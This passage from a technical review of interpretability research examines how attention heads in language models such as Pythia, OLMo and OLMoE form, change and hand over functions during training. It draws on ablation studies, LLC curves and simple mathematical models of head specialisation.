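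This is almost the reverse of Trott's result, where timing was regular but position varied. Part of the contrast probably comes from the measurements, since Trott followed only the strongest head, while the video study dated the onset of every selected head. Some video heads already had a concentration of around 0.4 at the first measured checkpoint, so tracking only the maximum would have hidden many of the later onsets. Applying the video study's method to all the heads in Pythia would show whether the onsets of its previous-token heads are also more scattered than they seem.

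It is unclear what the selected video heads contribute. When the researchers ablated ten of them while generating 32 clips, the error in how one frame led to the next was no higher than without ablation or after ablating ten random heads. But this error falls whenever a clip contains less motion, and ablation reduced motion, which may have hidden any harm from removing the heads.

### Attention patterns and causal effects

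Most of these onsets mark when an attention pattern appears, which may not be when the head becomes useful. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

Xu took the heads that belonged to a given type at the end of training and returned to earlier checkpoints. The first measurement there was selectivity, which compares the attention these heads gave to their expected position with the attention they gave to random positions. A ratio of 30 or more counts as having the pattern. Xu then set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size:

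$$z=\frac{\Delta-\text{average }\Delta\text{ of the random sets}}{\text{standard deviation of }\Delta\text{ across the random sets}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in loss or accuracy. If the heads matter, $z$ should be positive for loss and negative for accuracy. Some of the results were:

| Model and training step | Head type | Selectivity | $z$ for loss | $z$ for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
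| Pythia 1B, 512 | Previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 1,000 | First-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo 1B, 1,000 | First-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 100,000 | First-token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 200,000 | First-token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

First-token heads attend mainly to the first token of the text. In OLMo 1B at step 1,000, they did not yet prefer that token, but removing them already reduced accuracy. In OLMoE, their selectivity increased sixfold between steps 100,000 and 200,000, while the damage from removing them changed little. By contrast, the previous-token heads of Pythia 1B already had a strong attention pattern at step 512, but removing them did no harm. Xu concludes that attention selectivity is distinct from function, not just a less sensitive measure of it.

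This affects how to interpret Trott's onset, since step 512 is at the beginning of the period when previous-token attention appeared. The pattern may form before the rest of the network uses it much. A plausible reason is that induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, don't emerge in Pythia until about twice as many tokens into training. In the two-layer model, too, the previous-token pattern began to form before the effect of ablating those heads rose.

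Another possible explanation for the first-token result is that OLMo's future first-token heads had a different function at first, as several heads in the two-layer model did, and that their function changed along with their attention pattern. Ablation shows that the heads mattered at step 1,000, but not that they already had their final function. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to identify which predictions ablation made worse at each checkpoint.

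The $z$ values are also less precise than they look, because five random sets give only a rough estimate of the normal spread. A set of heads no different from the random ones would still do the most damage of the six sets one time in six. Xu points out that one result in OLMo 1B reached 36 standard deviations on loss partly because the five random sets happened to have very similar effects. Xu also tested previous-token heads at only one intermediate checkpoint, which is not enough to establish a general delay between pattern and function.

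The same paper shows why researchers should test groups of heads as well as individual types. Xu clustered heads by whether their attention became focused on the same texts. In OLMo 1B, ablating one group of ten heads reduced accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. In OLMoE, the clustering agreed with known head types much better than chance, but ablating a group of 22 heads lowered the loss. Heads with matching LLC curves would need a similar test before researchers could treat them as a functional group.

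The most direct next step for previous-token heads would be to ablate the strongest one at every available checkpoint in Trott's 36 runs. This would show how long the effect lags behind the attention pattern and whether the delay is as regular as the onset. The models are small enough that Trott ran them on a laptop.

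## Heads that lose, gain or hand over a function

Labeling heads by their function at the last checkpoint can miss what they did earlier, and it leaves out heads that once performed a function and then stopped. Turnover occurs when a network keeps a function but the components that perform it change. When this happens, two heads can end training with the same label even though one performed the function almost from the start and the other took it over late.

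### Sequences that move between heads

Wang and colleagues compared the tokens that each head in the two-layer language model affected most at step 8,500 and at the end of training, and found that some heads had changed function. The heads that would become previous-token heads were still helping to predict memorised sequences at step 8,500, but had already begun to shift their attention to the previous token. The two functions may be similar, because a head that completes a three-token sequence often has to attend to the previous token.

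Some sequences moved from one multigram head to another. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", and head 1:0 did not appear to. By the end, 1:0 had taken over these phrases, while 0:0 kept only the cases where "ago" completes a longer word, such as "Santiago" or "archipelago". Head 0:7 at first helped complete comparisons such as "more … than" (the tokenizer splits "than" into "th" and "an"), and 1:1 later took over. All four heads finished as multigram heads, so we can't tell from a head's final type which sequences it gained or lost.

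The evidence for these moves is limited because each list contains only the 1,000 tokens that a head affects most. The phrase "years ago" could have dropped off 0:0's list because other tokens overtook it, or because 1:0 now compensates when researchers remove 0:0. It is also unclear from two checkpoints whether 1:0 gained the phrase before 0:0 lost it. Ablating both heads at every checkpoint and measuring the loss on a fixed set of "years ago" examples would answer both questions.

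### The multigram circuit

A single head can complete a simple pattern with a gap, such as "prevent … from", but more complex patterns may need heads in both layers. The two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until around stage LM3, so Wang and colleagues expected any coordination between the layers to begin about then. They thought it might displace some of the simple sequences that heads had already memorised.

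Their first clue came from LLC curves estimated on a one-layer transformer's predictions, which mostly reflect simple sequences. Each head's curve at first resembled its curve on ordinary text, but fell relative to it from around LM3. The relative fall was large for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which makes sense because they were switching from memorised sequences to other functions. It was also large for the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablation showed that they mainly helped with memorised sequences throughout training.

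The curves suggested that these heads were losing information about simple sequences, but did not show what the heads were doing instead. The lists of affected tokens showed that, by the end of training, removing head 0:7 harmed many of the same predictions as removing head 1:5, which closes brackets. At step 8,500, removing 0:7 had harmed different predictions. Head 1:5 attends mainly to the opening bracket, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely, so 0:7 might have switched to supplying information that 1:5 uses.

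The researchers tested for a connection with path patching:

1. Replace the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, and record what 1:5 then produces.
2. Run the network again with the first-layer heads intact, but insert the recorded output in place of 1:5's own.
3. Measure how much the loss rises.

The second run changes only the output of 1:5, so the rise in loss shows how much 1:5 relies on the first-layer heads. Suppose the loss on closing brackets is normally 1.0, but rises to 2.0 without 1:5 and to 1.6 with the recorded output. The first-layer heads would then account for 60% of what 1:5 contributes.

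On artificial sentences with nested brackets, path patching began to raise the loss at about the time the LLC curves had suggested. When the brackets weren't nested, it raised the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5. This difference is plausible because after "(a [b] c", the network must account for the square bracket already being closed, whereas with a single pair, 1:5 only has to find the opening bracket.

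The last piece of evidence comes from the weights. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each available position. The K-composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, measures how strongly a later head's keys depend on what an earlier head writes:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}.$$

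Here $W_{OV}$ describes what the earlier head writes, and $W_{QK}$ describes how the later head matches queries with keys. The size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the earlier head writes in only one direction, the score is 1 when the later head's keys depend on that direction alone, 0.71 when they depend equally on that direction and one other, and 0 when they do not depend on that direction.

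The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and rose again during LM4, when the scores between first-layer multigram heads and induction heads began to fall. Wang and colleagues call the cooperation between the two layers the multigram circuit. They conclude that multigram heads in both layers memorise simple sequences independently until around the end of LM3, when first-layer heads start to support the second-layer ones, which specialise in more complex patterns.

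The LLC curves narrowed the search to a group of heads and a period of training, but they couldn't show that the heads were connected or that brackets were involved. Path patching provides the strongest evidence of a connection, but it removed all the first-layer multigram heads together, so it doesn't establish a special role for 0:7. It also tested only one second-layer head on one kind of pattern. The K-composition scores cover more heads, but they show only that one head could use another's output, not that it does so on real text. The circuit is therefore fairly well supported for nested brackets and more speculative for other sequences.

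If the account is right, it helps explain why heads that share the multigram label develop differently in the two layers. During training, some come to supply information and others come to use it.

The current-token head may also have had a temporary role. Its K-composition with the second-layer multigram heads rose sharply towards the end of LM4 and fell just as sharply early in LM5.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

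Larger models show more turnover among heads with specific functions. Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* followed Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE across up to ten checkpoints each. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that induction should copy at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions.

The study also tracked first-token heads, which are often called attention sinks. These are the amounts of training text, in billions of tokens, at which each model passed several milestones:

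| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of all heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of all heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu concludes that induction heads and sinks form in separate transitions, with sinks needing 10 to 20 times as much training text in OLMo and OLMoE. The size of the gap depends on the milestones, since three induction heads is a much lower threshold than sinks in half of all heads. In OLMoE, a few sinks already existed at 20 billion tokens, the earliest available checkpoint, so the two types may have started to form at similar times. Sinks did, however, keep spreading long after the first induction heads had formed. The spread was gradual in Pythia and OLMoE but abrupt in OLMo, where sinks went from 7% to 70% of heads between two neighbouring checkpoints.

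To measure turnover, Xu compared the first set of induction heads in each model with the final set:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{heads in both sets}}{\text{heads in either set}}.$$

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100. A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that heads lost their function. The overlap is one third if a model starts with head A and later adds B and C, but also if it starts with A and B and then replaces B with C. OLMo gained induction heads and lost none, while Pythia and OLMoE gained some and lost others.

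These are some of the individual heads, with their selectivity for the induction pattern:

| Model | Head | When induction heads first appeared | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4:4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | 5:7 | 164 | About 50 |
| Pythia 1B | 7:0 | Below 50 | 113 |
| OLMo 1B | 12:8 | 1 | 56 |
| OLMoE | 7:15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | 6:1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | 9:8 | 25 | 165 |

The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE, 7:15 and 6:1, lost the pattern almost completely, so turnover isn't limited to heads near the threshold. In Pythia, heads 4:4 and 7:0 both finished as induction heads, but 4:4 passed the threshold by 6 billion tokens and 7:0 only between 21 and 80 billion. Judged by attention, their component trajectories clearly differ.

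Sinks developed differently. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and Xu reports that no head stopped being a sink. But Xu also dates OLMo's first sink to 10 billion tokens and classifies no head as a sink at 23 or 52 billion, which is hard to reconcile with that report. The head may have kept its first-token attention but been reclassified because it attended even more selectively in some other way.

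The number of heads in a group can also change little while many heads leave and join. OLMoE went from 37 current-token heads to 44, as 22 of the original heads left the group and 29 new ones joined.

### Losing the attention pattern without losing the function

Xu also ablated heads to test whether those that lost the induction pattern still mattered for induction. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on an induction test when the heads' outputs are set to zero. As in Xu's other ablation study, $z$ compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers, so a strongly negative value means the heads matter.

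| Heads removed | Change when induction heads first appeared | Change at the end | $z$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early induction heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE: 10:2, which became a sink | | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE: 6:1, which became a duplicate-token head | | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE: 3:15, always a duplicate-token head | | −3.2 | −5.6 |

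A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "a b c a", it attends to the first "a", whereas an induction head attends to "b". Head 6:1 had lost the induction pattern, but removing it still harmed induction. Removing heads that had become sinks no longer had a clear effect. Xu concludes that a head that becomes a sink leaves the induction circuit, while one that becomes a duplicate-token head stays in the circuit with a different function.

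This explanation fits the data, but it isn't clear exactly what the duplicate-token heads contribute. The two-head circuit described at the start doesn't need a separate step to find the earlier occurrence, so OLMoE may use an additional mechanism. Only OLMoE had former induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, and Xu had only one training run per model. Final accuracy was only 4–5%, so a loss of 3.1 points is most of the model's accuracy, but small random effects also matter at that level.

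Whether a head seems to have handed over its function can therefore depend on the measure. Attention scores suggest that head 6:1 left the induction circuit, but ablation suggests that it still contributes to it.

Xu also tracked the effective number of independent directions in a head's output, a measure that doesn't depend on a particular attention pattern. In Pythia's head 4:4, this number rose from 3 to 27 by about 0.5 billion tokens, well before the head attended in the induction pattern. In the heads that later lost the pattern, it rose and then fell along with their induction scores. Changes in this number can show that a head's role is changing, but not what the role is, because heads of several types had high values.

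### Handing over subject–verb agreement

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". To choose correctly, a model has to make the verb agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet".

The researchers measured two things for each head at several checkpoints. Let $G$ be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verbs. Then

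$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{ablated}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swapped}}}{G-G_{\text{other}}}.$$

$G_{\text{ablated}}$ is the value of $G$ after replacing the head's output with its average, and $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is the value after replacing it with the head's output on the matching sentence with the other subject ("The key to the cabinet"). $G_{\text{other}}$ is the value when the input is that other sentence. All three still compare the verbs in the original order, so $G_{\text{other}}$ is normally negative. If $G$ is 4, $G_{\text{ablated}}$ is 1, $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is −1 and $G_{\text{other}}$ is −4, then necessity is 75% and sufficiency is 62.5%. A head's score is the lower of the two.

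In Pythia 1B, the main heads had these scores:

| Training step | Head 15:7 | Head 15:2 | Head 13:7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | Below 2% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Head 13:7 takes over as head 15:7 declines. The model's accuracy hardly reflects this change, since it was already 99.0% at step 2,000 and finished at 94.8%. A function trajectory that records only the strongest head's score would also miss most of the change, because the highest score at each checkpoint dips from 51% to 41% and then recovers.

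The new head's job differed somewhat from that of the old ones. Heads 15:7 and 15:2 took their information almost entirely from the subject, whereas 13:7 increasingly read from the preposition as well. Yao and colleagues also found that some neurons, in the layers that process each position separately, remained involved in agreement but worked with a different head. The number of neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on both measures fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the end. The change of heads was thus part of a wider reorganisation, in which some components kept their function while the route between them changed.

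The researchers also studied ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The strongest head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of them, and none kept the same three strongest heads. Two of the six runs had sudden rises in loss, which may have disrupted their circuits. Excluding these two, the strongest head changed in four of eight runs, so handovers are common but don't always happen, even with the same design and training method.

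### One function, a changing number of heads

A function can also become more or less concentrated in one head. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten training runs of Pythia-160M. One task was to complete the sentence about John giving a drink to Mary that Tigges and colleagues also used. He, Wu and colleagues also ran the model on a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". They then copied some heads' outputs at the last token of the second sentence into the model's run on the first. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred "John".

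The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs could change the answer in more than 90% of cases. All ten runs were 91–99% accurate on this task at the end of training, but the size of this set varied. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. The smallest set found in the remaining run had five heads. The best single head changed the answer in 99.4% of cases in one run and 23.6% in another.

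The size of the smallest set also changed during training. He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints on four tasks and kept the 161 cases in which accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The size changed in 106 of them. This figure may overstate the turnover, because the researchers counted a change at any of three success thresholds. A head that falls from 91% to 89% may no longer count as a sufficient set on its own, although it works almost as well as before. But the count misses cases where one head replaces another and the size stays the same.

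One run provides stronger evidence. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29% at the end. The head that reached 93% must have fallen to 29% or lower, although the best head may have differed between checkpoints. The smallest sufficient set grew from one head to five, with several reversals. Seven of the changes were between one head and more than one, so the network apparently returned to a single-head solution three times.

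For this run, tracking the function by its strongest head would show a steep decline, even though the network never lost the function. In Pythia 1B, the strongest agreement head's score did not show a handover between heads. Measuring the function by the network's accuracy avoids the false decline but does not show which heads are responsible.

### Changing roles in OLMo-7B

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tracked many more heads, all 1,024 in OLMo-7B, while the model learned facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They traced which heads contributed to each predicted token and sorted the heads by how widely they contributed. A general head contributed, on average, to more than 10% of all tokens in the sentences. An entity head did so for the tokens of the subject and the answer. A relation-answer head did so for the answers to one kind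 of question, such as capitals, and an answer-specific head for the answer to a particular fact. They gave each head the broadest role it qualified for.

| Role | First checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including entity heads | 113 | 423 |

General heads were relatively stable, while answer-specific heads had the highest turnover. The answer-specific heads at the last intermediate checkpoint had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the final model. Hakimi and colleagues describe this checkpoint as the one just before the final model, but it comes 838 billion tokens into a run of about 2.7 trillion. More than two-thirds of training was still to come, so the low overlap doesn't show that roles were still changing rapidly at the end.

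A head can also change roles without losing a function. Suppose a head contributes only to the answer "Ottawa", which makes it answer-specific. The dataset has 19 facts about capitals, so if the head starts contributing to a second one, it can pass the 10% threshold and become a relation-answer head. It would leave the answer-specific group while still contributing to "Ottawa". Some of the turnover therefore probably reflects heads becoming more widely useful, which fits the finding that specialised heads tended to move to more general roles.

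Other heads became inactive, and many inactive heads became active. The feed-forward layers changed less, but Hakimi and colleagues caution that each layer might look general because it contains many neurons. They also used a much higher threshold for these layers. They did not ablate the heads, so the results show changes in estimated contributions rather than confirmed changes in function.

### Whether this contradicts the two-layer result

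Heads of the same final type can take on their function early or late in training, and probably with interruptions, while the network performs the function steadily. Heads of one final type in the same network therefore do not always share a component trajectory. Heads 4:4 and 7:0 in Pythia 1B are the clearest example, at least for attention. The successor heads that swapped places in Tigges and colleagues' study of Pythia-160M are another.

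Wang and colleagues' result is narrower than that rule. Their two induction heads also formed several thousand steps apart, but K-means still grouped them because other heads differed from them more. The delay between Pythia's 4:4 and 7:0 was between 5% and 25% of the training run, which isn't necessarily a larger share than in the two-layer model. The delay is far larger than the two-layer model's on a logarithmic time scale, because 7:0 needed at least three times as much text as 4:4. So whether the larger model's results seem to contradict the smaller one's depends partly on how researchers space the checkpoints.

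The length of training may matter more than the number of weights. In the two-layer model, the induction heads had formed by step 17,000 of 50,000, so the full run was about three times as long as it took to form them. Pythia 1B had induction heads by step 3,000 of 143,000, so its full run was almost 50 times as long as it took to form them. Training of the two-layer model may have stopped before much turnover could happen. The model also has only two induction heads, and two of the three repeat runs have only one, so there are few heads to share the function or take it over.

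A study that labels heads only at the end of training would count Pythia's early induction heads that became sinks as sinks. Their early histories would make sinks look more varied, and the comparison of induction heads would include only heads that kept or gained the function. Labeling heads at every checkpoint would allow a fairer test of whether heads have similar curves while they are doing the same job.

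Researchers have used attention, ablation, swapped outputs and estimated contributions to document turnover in heads' functions, but apparently not the LLC. A head's LLC might change sharply when the head becomes a sink, or stay high if the head still matters in some other way. It might also change because other heads change, since the estimate depends on the whole network's loss.

The evidence doesn't contradict the two-layer result, but it gives good reason to test that result in larger models before extending it to them. Researchers could start by estimating LLC curves for three heads in Pythia 1B. Head 4:4 kept the induction pattern, 7:0 gained it late, and 5:7 mostly lost it. If the curve of 7:0 came to resemble that of 4:4 as 7:0 gained the pattern, and the curve of 5:7 moved away from that of 4:4 as 5:7 lost it, the LLC would be tracking each head's current function. Training the two-layer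 model for ten times as long would show whether its own groups persist.

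## Mathematical models of why heads develop alike or apart

The experiments show heads that start alike, drift apart and sometimes exchange functions, but they don't explain why. Researchers have looked for explanations in much simpler networks, where they choose the patterns in the data and can often solve the equations of training. These networks have no induction circuit, and their training curves plot attention and weights instead of the LLC, so the results don't apply directly to the two-layer language model.

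### Strong patterns first

The simplest model is a deep linear network with two layers of weights and no attention heads. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) studied it in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as "can fly". A single layer could compute the same predictions but would learn them differently.

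Saxe and colleagues break the data into patterns, each of which links a set of items to a set of properties. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one strong pattern separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. A pattern's strength $s$ measures how much of the data it accounts for. If $a(t)$ is the amount of the pattern that the network has learned by time $t$, then

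$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s-a),\qquad a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Learning starts slowly because each layer's updates are proportional to the other layer's weights, which are tiny at first. It slows down again near the end because little error remains. The result is an S-shaped curve.

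Setting $a(t)=s/2$ gives the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\Big).$$

From a start of 0.001, patterns with strengths 4 and 2 have these times, in units of $\tau$:

| Strength | Half learned, two layers | Rise from 10% to 90%, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

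When the two-layer network has half learned the stronger pattern, the weaker one has reached only 3% of its final value. A one-layer network learns both at the same speed. Starting the two-layer network a thousand times closer to zero delays the stronger pattern from time 1.04 to 1.90, but its rise still takes 0.55. A long wait followed by a quick rise can therefore look like a sudden stage, even though the same equation holds throughout.

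The strength of the network's prediction about a single fact can rise and then fall. For a while it predicts that salmon can fly, because it learns that a salmon is an animal before it learns to tell fish from birds. So a peak in a curve doesn't necessarily mean the data changed.

The smooth curves describe how the network learns each pattern, though, and not necessarily how its individual units develop. Saxe and colleagues' solution doesn't determine how the units in the middle of the network share the patterns. Suppose a network has two middle units and two patterns to learn. From one random start, each unit might learn one pattern, and their curves would rise at different times. From another, both units might learn half of each pattern and follow identical curves with two steps. The network's predictions would be the same in both cases. In this model, the data determine the function trajectories,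 but the component trajectories also depend on the starting weights. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) also points out that a network with fewer middle units than patterns learns only the strongest patterns.

### Heads that compete, then divide the work

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) asked whether attention heads specialise from the start. They generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve tokens, divided into three groups of four. Influence fell by a factor of 1.7 from each group to the next one farther back. They trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on 9,000 sequences.

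At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

To explain this, they simplified the task so that the model predicts numbers instead of tokens, each group contains a single position, and heads attend by position alone. Apart from a constant due to noise, the loss is then

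$$\frac12\sum_i\Big\lVert A_i-\sum_k s_{k,i}V_k\Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $A_i$ is the matrix that the model should apply to the token at position $i$ (zero if the position is irrelevant), $s_{k,i}$ is the share of head $k$'s attention on position $i$, and $V_k$ is the matrix that head $k$ applies to every token it attends to.

The heads start with nearly even attention and with $V_k$ near zero. Every $V_k$ first moves towards a mixture of the target matrices in which the strongest has the most weight. This makes attention to the strongest position especially useful, so attention grows fastest there and pulls $V_k$ further towards that position's matrix. Because the heads receive nearly the same updates, they all develop the same way. Yüksel and colleagues prove that, under mild starting conditions, $h$ identical heads end up attending only to the strongest position, each supplying $1/h$ of the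 required matrix.

Heads that start slightly apart stay close for a limited time. If the initial difference is $\varepsilon$, it grows no faster than $\varepsilon e^{ct}$ for some constant $c$. By time $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(2c)$ it is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so an initial difference of 0.0001 is still at most 0.01. Heads that start identical never separate. In one experiment, a simplified transformer whose heads all had the same starting weights learned only the first pattern.

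When one head breaks away, its matrix changes before its attention does. Suppose it has learned half of the second pattern's matrix but still gives 40% of its attention to the first position. It then wrongly adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units of the second pattern at the first position. The other two heads cancel this by each learning −0.1 units. These negative values fade as the breakaway head's attention leaves the first position. The same temporary negative values appeared in the stripped-down transformer on the original task, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures more than the order of the stages.

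The proof that the breakaway head ends up with only the second pattern relies on further assumptions, including that the other heads adjust much faster than it does. In experiments, the two phases also appeared with two layers, with a different training algorithm, and when the farthest positions mattered most. When all three groups had equal influence, the network learned one group first and then the other two together. With only 600 training sequences, it gave little attention to the third group.

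This experiment has as many heads as patterns, so no two heads finish with the same function, and it can't show directly whether heads of the same final type develop alike. It does show that heads can perform the same function and follow nearly the same trajectory before ending up as different types.

### Redundant heads

Real networks often have more heads than they seem to need. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a model where this surplus matters. One token in each sequence carries a hidden signal, and the network must return that token. The signal combines a few fixed directions, with weights that vary from sequence to sequence. Each head scores the tokens by how well they match its own direction and converts the scores into attention with the usual softmax formula. The network then averages the heads' outputs.

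Training has two phases. The heads first move together towards the average signal, in a time that doesn't depend on $D$, the number of entries in each token's vector. They then separate after a time proportional to $\log D$. The time is logarithmic because a head's initial match with any direction is only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ and grows exponentially. With $D$ = 10,000, the first phase took about 1 unit of time and the second began at about 10 units.

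The heads learn the directions in order of how much the signal varies along them. Half the heads tend to align with each direction and half against it. With eight heads and three directions, they covered all eight combinations of signs. Sometimes too many heads went to one side at first, and a misplaced head later crossed over, which Sagitova and colleagues call an excursion. A head in this model can change its role partway through training because of its random start, even though the data stay the same.

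How heads divide the work also depends on the attention formula. Sagitova and colleagues tried an alternative to softmax that normalises the scores of all heads together. On the same kind of data, heads with this alternative tended to learn single directions instead of combinations of them.

Ordinary softmax makes redundant heads costly here, because each head's attention has to add up to 1. Take two heads with opposite alignments and a sequence of five tokens. Suppose the first head attends only to the right token, and the second spreads its attention evenly over the four wrong ones. On average, the right token gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.125, so the error is

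$$(1-0.5)^2+4\times0.125^2=0.31.$$

Silencing the second head and doubling the output of the first would reduce the error to zero. But permanently turning down the second head wouldn't help, because that head is the useful one when the signal has the opposite sign. The network needs to silence heads for some inputs only, which the alternative attention formulas allow.

In language models, attention sinks may serve a similar purpose, because a head can attend to the first token when it has nothing useful to add. This would fit Xu's finding that some early induction heads in Pythia 1B became sinks, but neither study tests the connection. The mathematical model also has only one layer and lacks the output weights that let a real network filter out much of this noise.

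### Similar trajectories with opposite signs

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found heads that develop alike in one sense and oppositely in another. Their one-layer transformer sees 40 input-output pairs that follow a noisy linear rule and predicts the output for a new input, much like the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues. Early in training, each head becomes simple enough to describe with two numbers. The network's prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

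$$\hat y=\sum_h \mu_h\,\frac{\sum_\ell y_\ell\, e^{\omega_h x_\ell\cdot x_q}}{\sum_\ell e^{\omega_h x_\ell\cdot x_q}},$$

where $x_\ell$ and $y_\ell$ are the example inputs and outputs. If $\omega_h$ is positive, the head attends most to inputs that resemble the new one. If it is negative, the head attends to inputs that point the opposite way. The factor $\mu_h$ scales what the head adds to the prediction, and it has the same sign as $\omega_h$.

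With two heads, training gave $\omega$ values of about 0.13 and −0.13 and $\mu$ values of about 3.5 and −3.5. The positive head adds the outputs of similar examples, and the negative head subtracts the outputs of opposite examples. Both head outputs contain the plain average of the example outputs, which is irrelevant to the new input. Subtracting one head's output from the other cancels this average, so two heads predict better than one.

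He, Pan and colleagues explain the signs with an approximate formula for the loss. Early in training, $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ push each other towards the same sign, while another term pushes every $\mu_h$ by the same amount until they add up to zero, so the heads can't all be positive. Later terms make the sizes of the $\omega_h$ equal. Over the course of training, the size of $\omega_h$ rises and then falls in every head, while the size of $\mu_h$ rises steadily.

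A four-head network learned nearly the same predictor. It had one positive head, two negative heads that shared the other role, and a fourth that contributed almost nothing. The loss fixes the negative heads' total $\mu$ but not how they divide it, so values of −1.75 each would predict as well as −3 and −0.5. Two heads with the same function can therefore end with different values of $\mu$ solely because of their random initialization. Spare heads do no harm here, unlike in Sagitova and colleagues' model, because a head's $\mu$ can go to zero.

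Whether the positive and negative heads develop alike depends on the measure. If their $\omega$ curves are mirror images, with equal size and opposite sign, the correlation between them is −1, but their weight-refined LLCs should be the same. Changing the sign of the new input changes the sign of the correct output, so changing the signs of all the $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ leaves the loss unchanged. With two mirror-image heads, this is the same as swapping them, so any change to one head affects the loss as much as the mirror-image change to the other. Clustering by LLC would group the two heads together, while clustering by signed attention weights would separate them.

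### What this predicts for clustering

The models of Yüksel and colleagues and of Sagitova and colleagues both predict that heads will have similar curves early in training, whatever their final type. Observations of the two-layer language model fit this prediction, since its heads' curves started together and the future induction heads at first helped with memorised sequences. But heads with random weights would probably have similar LLCs anyway, and a shared trend could keep them similar, so the match is weak evidence for competition.

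Ablating several heads at once would be a better test. If three heads each supply a third of one pattern, removing one causes 1/9 of the squared error that removing all three causes, and removing two causes 4/9. If each head had its own unrelated pattern, the error from removing several would be the sum of their separate errors. Competition therefore predicts that removing early heads together does much more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. Dependence between layers could also cause this, so the test should use heads from the same layer.

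A second prediction is that the data determine when heads develop, with stronger patterns learned first. The order of stages in the two-layer model and the common schedule across Pythia models both fit this. But the order of stages could also have another cause. In the two-layer model, unlike the one-layer models, induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so they would have to develop later even if induction were the strongest pattern in the text.

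Changing the data could separate the two causes. Induction head 1:6, which seems to specialise in code, formed later than 1:7. If it was delayed because its pattern is weaker, training on more code should shorten the delay. In the deep linear network, doubling a pattern's strength from 2 to 4 shortens its half-learning time by 45%. The effect may be a different size in a language model, but it should be in the same direction.

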